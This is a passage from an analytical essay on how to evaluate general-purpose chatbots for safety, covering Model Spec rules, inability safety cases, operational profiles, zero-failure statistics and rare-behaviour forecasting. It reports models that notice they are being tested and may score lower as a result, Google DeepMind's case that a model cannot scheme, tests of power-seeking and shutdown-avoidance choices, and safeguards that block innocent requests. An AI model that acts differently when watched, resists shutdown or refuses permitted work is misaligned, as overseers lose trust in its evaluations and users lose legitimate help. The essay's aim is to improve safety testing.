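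Still, engineers don't always need to know a product's purpose to test it. The boiler test needed only a working pressure, which is an operating condition. David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, gives the example of a metal rod. Its maker can rate it for a certain load, at certain temperatures, for a certain time, without knowing whether it will end up in a bridge or a bookcase. The buyer then checks whether the rating suits the intended use. If Gebru and Torres's opening premise requires both a purpose and operating conditions, it is too strong.

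Their argument then depends more on their other premise, that a general system has no defined conditions either. A developer could define some, such as "questions in English from adults", but a test under those conditions would not reliably show how the model handles questions that weren't tested. A rod that holds a tonne will also hold half a tonne, so one hard test covers many easier ones. Questions can't be ordered that way. A model may solve difficult physics problems and then mislead a parent about a dose, or refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another. Evaluators of language models have nothing nearly as dependable as the physics that lets engineers predict how a rod will bear untested loads. Raji and colleagues had already objected, in 2021, to benchmarks presented as measures of general ability.

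Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can test a general chatbot for everything, but some tests may still be possible. Engineers verify a product by checking that it meets its requirements, which only makes sense if it could fail to meet them. A rod, for example, fails if it bends too far under its rated load. Manheim argues that nobody has written down what counts as failure for a language model. A red team can look for known problems, but without an agreed standard the model can't pass or fail, and calling it "partly safe" or "good enough for consumer use" is meaningless.

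Manheim also says that a developer who releases a model without stating what it can safely be used for has released an unsafe model. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, since if "safe" has no meaning without a standard, neither should "unsafe". One reader objected that a rod is equally strong whether or not a standard exists, and that the standard only affects whether it is wise to rely on the rod. This seems right, but most of Manheim's point still holds. Evaluators need grounds for relying on a model, and it is hard to see what those could be if nobody has said which results would count against it.

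But Manheim asks for less than Gebru and Torres do. He wants a definition of failure, and one can often define failure without specifying a purpose. For example, a kettle must not give electric shocks, whatever its owner uses it to make.

### Rules in place of a purpose

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, is an attempt to define failure for a general-purpose model. An evaluator can take a rule from it, write requests that tempt the model to break the rule, and count how often it does. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the February 2025 version, said that the "Stay in bounds" section was meant to cover every reason a model should refuse a request. In principle, that gives testers a complete list of one kind of failure.

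OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the absolute prohibitions did not change. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the document now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" because people use it in so many ways and settings.

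Some rules can be tested without a context. A tester can check whether a model will ever produce sexual images of children, and the result means the same thing in a school as in a bank. Testing most of the five values, however, requires a scenario. Infobae describes one of the document's examples, in which the model helps someone compare job offers. It may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. This rule names no application, but to test it an evaluator has to invent a person, the earlier conversation and the job offers.

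Some rules also change from one application to the next. Under OpenAI's "chain of command", the company sets outer limits, the firms that build applications give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within what remains. The October version moved the rule about controlling and reporting side effects, such as files an agent deletes while doing a task, down to the user level. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override rules at that level. So an evaluator needs to see the instructions in a conversation to know whether deleting a file was a failure or was permitted.

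A model can also follow its rules and still be unsafe. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants models to follow the chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result, rather than decide which instructions to obey by judging what is good for society. There are good reasons for this, but a high score on tests of the Model Spec therefore partly measures obedience. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies, because a model that writes a polite email about a project deadline has broken no rule, even if the email contains a malicious link.

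The examples in the document are also not always useful as tests. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. A benchmark built only from them would probably give misleadingly high scores. OpenAI says that current models do not yet fully follow the updated document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

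Despite these limits, an evaluator is much better off with the rules than without them, because a published rule gives auditors a claim to check. The security firm Trail of Bits argued in *ToB NTIA Comments* that an audit should check a claim for which somebody is accountable, since a generally accepted benchmark may have nothing to do with that claim.

### The argument from inability

Developers can also answer Gebru and Torres without a list of rules. If a model is unable to cause some severe harm, it can't cause that harm in any application, including ones nobody has thought of. Developers call this an inability argument. It usually forms part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the broadest form of the claim, that a system cannot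 cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it.

A claim that broad needs a lot of support. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out the usual structure of the argument. A red team works out how users, or the AI system itself, could cause the harm if there were no restrictions. It then designs simpler stand-in tasks that a system would have to be able to do to carry out the real plan. The system must fail these tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it to succeed at them, and the developer must have reason to think that such fine-tuning brings out whatever ability is there. The system must also remain incapable of causing the harm as people modify it after release. The red team must be about as good at inventing harmful strategies as the people who will have access to the system.

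That final condition raises the problem of unknown uses again, because a red team can't design a stand-in for a plan it never thought of. Nobody could list everything people might do with a chatbot. Listing the ways to cause a catastrophe is still hard, but it is a much smaller task.

Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind about the danger that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro might secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that to do severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and enough awareness of its own situation, so lacking either would prevent the harm. It then used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that the model fell short. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the argument for being unusually explicit and for avoiding the harder problem of proving that the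 model has good goals.

Testing has to be thorough because a model can fail a test for several reasons. It may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, had poor instructions, or lacked a tool that a real attacker would give it. One success is enough to show that the ability exists, but repeated failures can't quite rule it out. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' safety policies commonly commit them to not underestimating their models. Yet companies have some incentive to underestimate them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that builds the best possible hacking tool from its own model may have to admit that it released something dangerous, so it is better off not finding out. For this reason, they want outsiders to lead such tests.

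Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) shows how difficult it is to judge a model's safety before its use is known. Refusals lowered scores on several biology tests, so Anthropic took those scores from an earlier version without the safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions much.

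More recently, models have increasingly recognised when they are being tested, which complicates evaluation. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI's latest model did worse on biology tests because it had noticed it was being tested. OpenAI's own results showed little progress since the previous model, while one outside group found large improvements. His explanation could account for this difference, but so could the groups' use of different tests.

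### What happens once the model has the ability

The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do something dangerous fails once the model can do it, even if the testing is flawless. Buhl and colleagues predicted in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that early safety cases would rely on inability and later ones could not. In January 2025, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year" (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). In the same article, Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models, said that developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores, the assumption being that a model that couldn't pass a biology quiz presumably couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

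Models now pass the quizzes easily. On a test of practical virology questions with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the experts Anthropic used for comparison averaged 0.221. In cybersecurity, OpenAI no longer claims that its leading models lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and one with Critical capability could open up new routes. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in an upcoming model. By the time it released that model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model had reached the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected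 systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is at Critical for cybersecurity and High for both biology and AI self-improvement.

In some areas, Anthropic still argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. It divides the danger from chemical and biological weapons into two levels. A model at CB-1 can give significant help with known weapons to people with a basic technical education, and a model at CB-2 can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, so it treats the model as if it had and relies on safeguards. It concludes that the model has not reached CB-2. Biology specialists gave the model a median rating of 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, for how much it helped them, and no expert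 has yet rated any of the company's models as equal to a world-leading specialist.

Both levels include a description of the user. A model that could not help an undergraduate might still help a professor, or the reverse. In Anthropic's exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model usually caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. What a model can do therefore depends partly on who is using it. A finding that a model cannot do something applies to every use only if the testers have covered every relevant kind of user, or at least the most dangerous kind.

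The remaining claims of inability also depend heavily on judgement. MCNAIR's independent *Review of the CB risk determination* observes that the CB-2 finding relies on labour-intensive tests. Anthropic reached the same finding for the 5.2 models, released two months later. Graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for another recent model, though none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it. This repeats Manheim's complaint that it is hard to know how much a pass shows if nobody names a failing result in advance.

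Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, it has to argue that safeguards will stop people from using that ability, and safeguards depend on context. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, with filters that block riskier work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is mostly for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Vetting is, in effect, a way to get from outside the model the facts that Narayanan and Kapoor said it lacked. They also predicted that safeguards without those facts would block innocent requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's do. It reports about 55% fewer blocks in Fable 5.2 than in 5.1 with no loss of protection. If so, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

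A developer can rely on a model's inability to cause harm only when the harm requires a rare skill, which the developer can hope the model lacks. Most harms require only common skills, such as writing an email or stating the dose of a painkiller, and few customers would want a chatbot that could do neither.

### A knife, a search engine and a chatbot

Both arguments are easier to understand with a simpler product, such as a kitchen knife. Gebru and Torres's argument doesn't apply, because a knife has a defined purpose. Its maker can check that the blade won't snap in a frozen loaf and that the handle isn't slippery when wet. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies in full, because nothing in the knife restricts it to cutting food. The maker also couldn't argue that the knife is incapable of harm, since a knife that couldn't cut anyone would cut food badly. People accept the risk because they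 know roughly what knives can do, and because other protections, such as laws and locked drawers, are outside the knife.

A search engine has a defined function, to find pages that match a query, but no defined subject. Testers can check whether the results are relevant and whether they include pages nobody should see. But they can't tell whether someone who searches for dangerous combinations of cleaning products wants to avoid them or make them. So Gebru and Torres's argument applies in part, because testers can define failure for the search but not for what the person does afterwards. The pages also existed before the search, and the reader can usually see who published them.

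Even the function of a general chatbot is vague. "Respond helpfully to text" rules out very little, and the chatbot's answer may be something nobody has ever written or checked. Both arguments apply more fully to a chatbot than to the search engine, but the difference is one of degree. Relative to everything each one does, a tester can name many ways for a knife to fail, fewer for a search engine, and fewer still for a chatbot, but can always name some.

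### Claims that need a context and claims that do not

Whether an evaluator needs to know how a model will be used therefore depends on the claim being evaluated. The invented examples below range from claims that need no context to claims that need a great deal.

| Claim about a model | What the evaluator must know about its use |
|---|---|
| It never produced sexual images of children in 100,000 attempts to make it do so | Nothing, because the images are harmful in any use |
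| It misstates the adult limit for a painkiller in 2% of answers | Nothing |
| It breaks a published rule half as often as the previous model on the same requests | Nothing, but the result may not hold for other requests |
| It can't give serious help with a new biological weapon | How skilled and well-funded the attackers are, and what tools they have |
| An error rate of 2% is acceptable | Who relies on the answers, and who might catch a mistake |
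| Its refusals prevent more harm than they cause | Who is asking, and what they do after a refusal |
| It is safe | All the contexts of use that matter, and how common each one is |

Developers tend to have evidence for the claims near the top of the table, while the public is mostly interested in the claim in the last row. Results from the top rows can't prove that last claim, however many there are, but they can disprove it. For example, a model that readily produced sexual images of children would be unsafe in every context, and no study of its users would be needed to establish that.

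A developer can also limit its claim to the conditions it tested, as the maker of a metal rod does. It might state that it has tested a chatbot on adults' questions about common medicines, in English and with the filters switched on, but not on questions about children's doses. A firm building an app for parents would then know it had more testing to do. But the tired parent using the general chatbot at night would probably never see the statement.

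## How the mix of uses changes the measured risk

Calling a chatbot safe requires knowing how often it fails in each context of use and how common each context is. The use distribution is the share of all use that occurs in each context. If two companies released the same model, one could see twice as many failures per conversation as the other just because its customers used the model for different things.

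### Working out the overall rate

Let q(c) be the share of use that falls to context c, and r(c) the rate at which the model fails there. To get the overall failure rate R, multiply the two for each context and add up the results:

R = Σ q(c) × r(c)

In this invented example, people use a chatbot for only four things. For every 100,000 conversations of each kind, it fails in 10 about writing, 20 about coding, 200 about health and 500 in which someone wants emotional support. The table shows the expected failures in 100,000 conversations overall for two mixes of these uses.

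| Context | Failure rate per 100,000 | Share in mix A | Failures in mix A | Share in mix B | Failures in mix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10 | 50% | 5 | 45% | 4.5 |
| Coding | 20 | 40% | 8 | 30% | 6 |
| Health | 200 | 8% | 16 | 15% | 30 |
| Emotional support | 500 | 2% | 10 | 10% | 50 |
| All use | | 100% | 39 | 100% | 90.5 |

The overall rate more than doubles between the two mixes, even though the model is the same. Most of the increase comes from emotional support conversations, which still make up only one in ten conversations.

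The average also hides large differences between people. If failures are independent, someone who uses this chatbot only to write code has about an 82% chance of having 1,000 conversations without a failure, while someone who uses it only for emotional support has less than a 1% chance.

The number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of conversations. Ten million conversations would produce about 3,900 failures in mix A and 9,050 in mix B. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation for real models, and repeats it with three definitions of failure because the totals depend on what is counted. The narrowest definition covers only harmful answers, the second adds answers that should have been refusals, and the third also adds gibberish.

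A plain count gives a garbled cover letter the same weight as a dangerous reply to a suicidal person. One remedy is to weight the failures in each context by how bad a typical one is, then add them up to get a harm score. Suppose the weights are 1 for writing and coding, 10 for health and 50 for emotional support. Mix A then has a harm score of 673. Now suppose an update halves the failure rates in writing and coding but raises the rate in emotional support from 500 to 600. The overall failure rate drops from 39 to 34.5, so the update looks better on that measure, but the harm score rises to 766.5.

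The weights are judgements, and people will disagree about them. Leaving them out is also a judgement, because it sets them all to 1. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats reliability and safety separately. A system that rarely fails can still be unsafe if those failures are catastrophic, and one that fails often can be safe if its failures are harmless.

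### Operational profiles

Software engineers have worked with use distributions, which they call "operational profiles", since the 1980s. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs did much to develop the idea. Musa (1996) writes in *The Operational Profile* that the original purpose was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would be realistic too.

Almost any program has far too many possible inputs to test, and changing a single bit of an input can turn success into failure. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, therefore suggest using statistics instead of trying to cover the inputs. Testers first agree what counts as a failure and estimate how often each kind of input occurs. They then run tests drawn in those proportions until they can say, with the confidence they want, that the failure rate is below a target. In one worked example, a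 program had failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time while its programmers corrected the faults. The calculation showed that it would probably need about five more hours of testing to reach its target.

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) defines an operational profile as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa argues for using the profile to test operations in proportion to their use, because companies often stop testing when a deadline arrives, and the most-used operations will have had the most testing by then.

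With the profile, evaluators can also avoid judging software by how many faults testers find. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this point to AI, using an older study of nine large IBM products. About a third of the faults in those products would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years would prevent ten times as many. By the same reasoning, the number of bad answers a red team collects is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will get one.

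Testing in proportion to use can miss failures in rare but dangerous uses. In mix A, only 200 of 10,000 test conversations would involve emotional support. The evaluator would expect one failure among them, and would have about a 37% chance of seeing none. Zhao points to a standard solution called importance sampling, in which the evaluator tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the extra tests in the calculation.

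The larger difficulty is getting the shares. Musa and Ackerman expected engineers to ask customers and study existing systems, which is reasonable for a new telephone exchange that will do much the same work as the old one. A developer of a general-purpose model can sometimes do something similar, as OpenAI does when it replays real conversations with a new model. Otherwise, the developer has to choose scenarios by judgement and guess how common they are.

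A guess is less misleading if the developer reports a range. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the profile from a log of use and carries the uncertainty through to the failure rate, so a short log produces a wide range. For the invented chatbot, each percentage point of use that moves from writing to emotional support adds 4.9 failures per 100,000. If the developer knows only that emotional support makes up 2% to 10% of use, with any increase replacing writing, the overall rate could be anywhere from 39 to about 78 per 100,000.

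### Moving test results to a new mix

When the mix of uses changes, a developer that has tested each context separately can multiply the old failure rates by the new shares instead of running new tests. This method, called reweighting, is how the table's figure of 39 becomes 90.5. It also works on pooled test results if the evaluator weights each result by its context's share of use divided by its share of the tests. If emotional support makes up a quarter of the tests but a tenth of use, each emotional support result counts as 0.4 of a test.

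Reweighting works only if the failure rate within each context stays the same. *More Agents, More Reliable?* therefore recommends dividing use into groups of about equally difficult requests. "Health" is probably too broad a group. If the earlier users were mostly pharmacists, and the people who raise its share from 8% to 15% are mostly tired parents asking about a child's dose, the failure rate for health will rise too, and the figure of 90.5 will be too low.

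The estimate also depends on having enough tests in the contexts whose share of use grows. Where one failure is expected in the 200 conversations about emotional support, the test might find none or two. At a 10% share of use, that context would then appear to contribute 0 or 100 failures per 100,000 conversations, while the true figure is 50.

Reliability estimates based on the wrong mix of uses tend to be too optimistic, according to Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*. Testers find and fix faults mainly in the parts of the software they expect people to use, so when people use other parts instead, they are using parts with more faults left. Wohlin's procedure estimates how many faults remain in each part and simulates the new pattern of use. In his invented example, testing had shown that a program ran for the required 50 units of time between failures.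 Under the new pattern, the first six simulated failures came after gaps of 1 to 30 units.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a program with two equally long branches, where 99% of the test runs went down one branch. If users later split evenly between the two, the upper limit on the program's failure rate rises 17-fold. If the tests had been split evenly and users mostly took one branch, the limit would not have changed.

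Testing in proportion to use, as Musa advises, is efficient if the developer knows the mix of uses, but Bishop's result implies that spreading tests more evenly is safer if the shares are guesses. Bishop can divide tests by the length of each piece of code, but a language model has no equivalent measure, so spreading tests evenly across contexts would only roughly imitate Bishop's method. It would still give the developer a usable failure rate for each context. Whatever the mix, the overall rate could then never exceed the rate in the worst context, which is 500 per 100,000 for the invented chatbot.

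Reweighting doesn't help with a context that has no tests. The evaluator would have to divide by zero, and can't calculate the missing failure rate from the shares of the other contexts.

### Use that nobody has tested

An evaluator can at least work out how much harm untested use could do. Let u be the share of use that lies outside the tested contexts. The failure rate there is unknown, but it can't be above 100%. The highest possible overall rate is therefore:

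(1 − u) × the rate in tested use + u

If a share u of use is untested and every conversation in it fails, the overall failure rate rises by almost exactly u. With 1% of use untested, there could be up to 1,000 such failures per 100,000 conversations, compared with the 39 found by testing in mix A. The tests would have to cover more than 99.96% of use to keep the possible failures in untested use from outnumbering those 39.

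Assuming that every untested conversation will fail is pessimistic, but *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests this kind of calculation as a minimum precaution. When a safety argument relies on an assumption, the evaluator can estimate how often the assumption is wrong and suppose that the system fails every time it is.

A developer can lower the limit by giving reasons to think that untested use has a lower failure rate. If that rate is no higher than for emotional support, the worst tested context, then untested use that makes up 1% of the total adds at most 5 failures per 100,000. This lowers the limit by a factor of 200, but the reduction depends entirely on an assumption about conversations nobody has looked at, so the assumption needs its own evidence.

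### Estimating the share not yet seen

A developer with a random sample of real use can apply the Good–Turing method to estimate how much use the sample missed. Ecologists use the method to estimate how likely they are to find a new species, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing.

A developer can estimate how much use is of kinds missing from a sample by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the size of the sample. If 10,000 conversations are sorted into narrow kinds of use and 150 kinds appear only once, then roughly 1.5% of all use is of kinds the sample doesn't contain. This works because a conversation taken out of the sample at random has a 1.5% chance of being the only one of its kind there. The next conversation to arrive is in nearly the same position, so its chance of being a new kind is about the same.

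If the developer then tests every kind of use in the sample and no others, the share u in the earlier formula is about 1.5%, so there could be 1,500 failures per 100,000.

The method assumes that the conversations are drawn independently and at random from a distribution of uses that doesn't change. A sample from a few hundred early testers breaks this assumption if the public will use the model differently. A sample also breaks it if a few heavy users supply most of the conversations, because they repeat themselves and make the sample seem to cover more of the range of uses than it does. The result also depends on how finely the developer sorts conversations into kinds of use. With four broad kinds, no kind would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. A sample collected before chatbots had web browsers can't show how much use will involve one.

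Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate can be far off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates the estimate's largest possible average error. For 10,000 conversations, this is about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly half of a 1.5% estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no method can estimate the unseen share reliably for every possible distribution, so a better formula would not remove the problem.

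*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a long run of random tests on ordinary software has exposed no error, the chance that the next test will expose one is at most the Good–Turing estimate. An error would be a new kind of behaviour, and the estimate covers all new kinds. This reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot whose conversations have been sorted by use, because the chatbot can fail at a familiar kind of request, or even at a request it answered well a minute earlier.

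### When a test finds no failures

Evaluators also remain uncertain about the uses they have tested, even when they see no failures. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

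After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or 100 per 100,000. Both mixes in the table have rates below that. The test would have a 31% chance of finding no failures under mix A and a 7% chance under mix B, so it could not reliably tell the two mixes apart. To show that the rate is no higher than 39 per 100,000, the developer would need about 7,700 conversations without a failure. To show that it is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million.

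*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) describes a rate of around one unsafe output in a million as plausible for models with safety training. An evaluator who samples ten answers to each prompt will almost never see an unsafe output.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same use distribution as later use, that the model stays the same, and that whoever judges the answers catches every failure. The trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 conversations are 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, and the model either succeeds on every rewording of a question or fails on every one. The evaluator then has only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

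Finding no failures also makes it hard to tell whether a model has improved. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures, either before or after further training. This showed that failures were rare in both versions, but not whether the training had made them rarer. A much larger and more expensive sample showed that the training had reduced the failure rate.

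Evaluators can run fewer tests if they know where failures are likely. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures follow patterns rather than being spread evenly, and used this to measure very low failure rates with fewer samples. However, the study used school mathematics problems generated from templates, which are easier to group by similarity than conversations about grief.

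### How far testing can go

Littlewood and Strigini asked what testing could show about software that must almost never fail. Their best-known example is the requirement that certain systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

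Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a program has run for some time without failing, and the tester had no earlier reason to think it reliable or unreliable, it has an even chance of running for the same time again before its first failure. To have even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failing, the tester would first need to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

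A tester who already had good reasons to trust the program could reach high confidence sooner, but those reasons would have to be very strong. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million, the tester would need to have been almost convinced before testing began.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for such reasons and found that each added only a little. One is a good record. If a company's methods have succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, if a developer's last ten models all turned out to be safe, the chance that the next one will be safe is about 92%. Even that is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and developers release new models largely because those models can do new things.

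They conclude that better statistics won't solve the problem, because there is too little evidence. One alternative they discuss is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

A chatbot is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and finish a million conversations quickly, though a person or a program still has to judge the answers. Most uses also don't need anything like aviation standards, since one poor cover letter in 10,000 does little harm. The argument matters most for the few harms where a single failure would be intolerable, such as serious help with a biological weapon.

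### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the probability that a model will misbehave in response to each question, which they call the elicitation probability. Evaluators normally ask each question once and record whether the model misbehaved. But a model may refuse a question 99 times and answer it the hundredth, so two questions that both drew a refusal can carry quite different risks.

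The evaluator then takes only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that these scores should rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The evaluator fits the line and extends it to larger numbers of questions. For example, a test of 1,000 questions shows how risk grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and the line then predicts the risk at the top 0.001%, a level expected once in 100,000 questions.

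For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, which matters because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). Much of it must have come from extremely small probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and true probability was under 0.02.

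The experiments also showed that a model can be risky across many questions even when no single question is very risky. If each of 10,000 questions has a one in 10,000 chance of drawing out dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues came closer to testing many applications by generating 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different personalities and different jobs, in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast how likely the most troublesome instructions were to make the model choose an action such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. However, the model only answered multiple-choice questions, and it might act differently when given a real task.

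Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. They expect the same trend to hold for the billions of queries that popular models receive, but in a related experiment their forecasts became more exaggerated the further they extrapolated.

The forecasts also assume that the test questions and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release to get representative questions. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people may use a model in new settings, but they did not test what happens when the distribution changes. A forecast based on mix A could therefore estimate the risk when a thousand times as many people use the chatbot in the same way, but not when they start using it for emotional support.

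## Choosing hypothetical uses to test

A developer that doesn't yet know how people will use a model can still imagine some uses and test those. Weidinger and colleagues suggested this in 2023 as a practical way to evaluate general-purpose systems. The developer can ask a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot tells a parent a safe dose of medicine for a feverish child, instead of asking whether the chatbot is safe in general. The developer can't test every possible use, so it has to decide which ones to imagine.

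### From an imagined use to a test

Weidinger and colleagues advise developers to define hypothetical applications and map the steps a user might take in each one. They call each map a "critical user journey", a term from a 2020 paper by Arguelles and colleagues. They advise developers to start with high-risk applications, then monitor real use after release to find what they failed to anticipate.

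In the journey map, the tired parent might describe the fever, ask how much painkiller is safe, read the answer, find a bottle in the cupboard, work out how many millilitres to pour, and return four hours later to ask about a second dose. A benchmark of medical facts tests only the answer about the dose. The map shows other possible failures, and an evaluator can write a test for each. The chatbot may never ask the child's age, or the painkiller in the bottle may be stronger than the one the answer was based on. The parent may also ask about the second dose in a new conversation, where the chatbot has no record of the first.

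Weidinger and colleagues see tests of hypothetical uses as a way to find possible risks early. They do not think these tests can replace the evaluation of real applications, partly because people often use products in ways nobody intended.

In 2025, Weidinger and colleagues suggested starting with either the riskiest fields, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or the applications that affect the most vulnerable people. They hope that making systems safe in these cases would make them safer for everyone.

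These two starting points can lead to different tests. In mix A, health and emotional support make up only 10% of the invented chatbot's use but 98% of its harm score, so a developer that tested just those two would find nearly all the harm. A developer working through medicine, law, education and finance might test health, which accounts for only 24% of the score, and never think of emotional support. Starting with vulnerable people would probably have led the developer to it.

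Real developers don't have these figures before release, but they can usually guess how bad a failure would be more easily than how often it will happen. They don't need usage data to know that a wrong drug dose is worse than a clumsy cover letter. This is the best argument for starting with high-risk uses.

### How MLCommons narrowed a general chatbot

MLCommons, a consortium of researchers and engineers from industry and universities, built a benchmark for general chatbots in this way. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* that the benchmark does not assess the safety of models "in general", because the same model may behave differently, and have to meet different standards, depending on who uses it and where.

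MLCommons chose a single use for its benchmark, an adult in Western Europe or North America chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The adult might look something up, describe a plan or ask for non-specialist advice. A good result does not apply to financial advice, education, therapy or customer service, for which MLCommons hoped to build separate benchmarks.

Next they described three types of user, or personas. The typical user means no harm. The malicious user wants to hurt someone but knows little about how to do it and knows no tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The vulnerable user is at risk of suicide or self-harm and is just as unskilled. Vidgen and colleagues admit that few real people fit neatly into one type.

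They then spent ten weeks listing hazards, meaning possible sources of harm. They reviewed more than 25 existing lists and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. They included a hazard if it involved something widely recognised as a crime or posed a particularly high risk to society or individuals. This produced 13 categories. The benchmark tested seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate.

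To create the prompts, experts wrote 725 fragments, such as "run an online scam", and inserted them into 32 templates covering 13 ways of talking to a chatbot. For example, the user might ask how to run a scam, ask whether it is a good idea, announce a plan to do it, or mention having once tried. This produced 43,090 prompts.

The templates also produced an unrealistic mix of users. About 86% of the prompts come from the malicious user, 12% from the typical user and under 3% from the vulnerable one. Hate accounts for 63% of the prompts because its templates repeat the same remark about many groups. Adding up all the failures would therefore have made the benchmark mostly a test of hate speech. Vidgen and colleagues avoid the worst effects of this imbalance by grading each hazard separately and using a model's lowest grade as its overall grade.

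### What the first version found and left out

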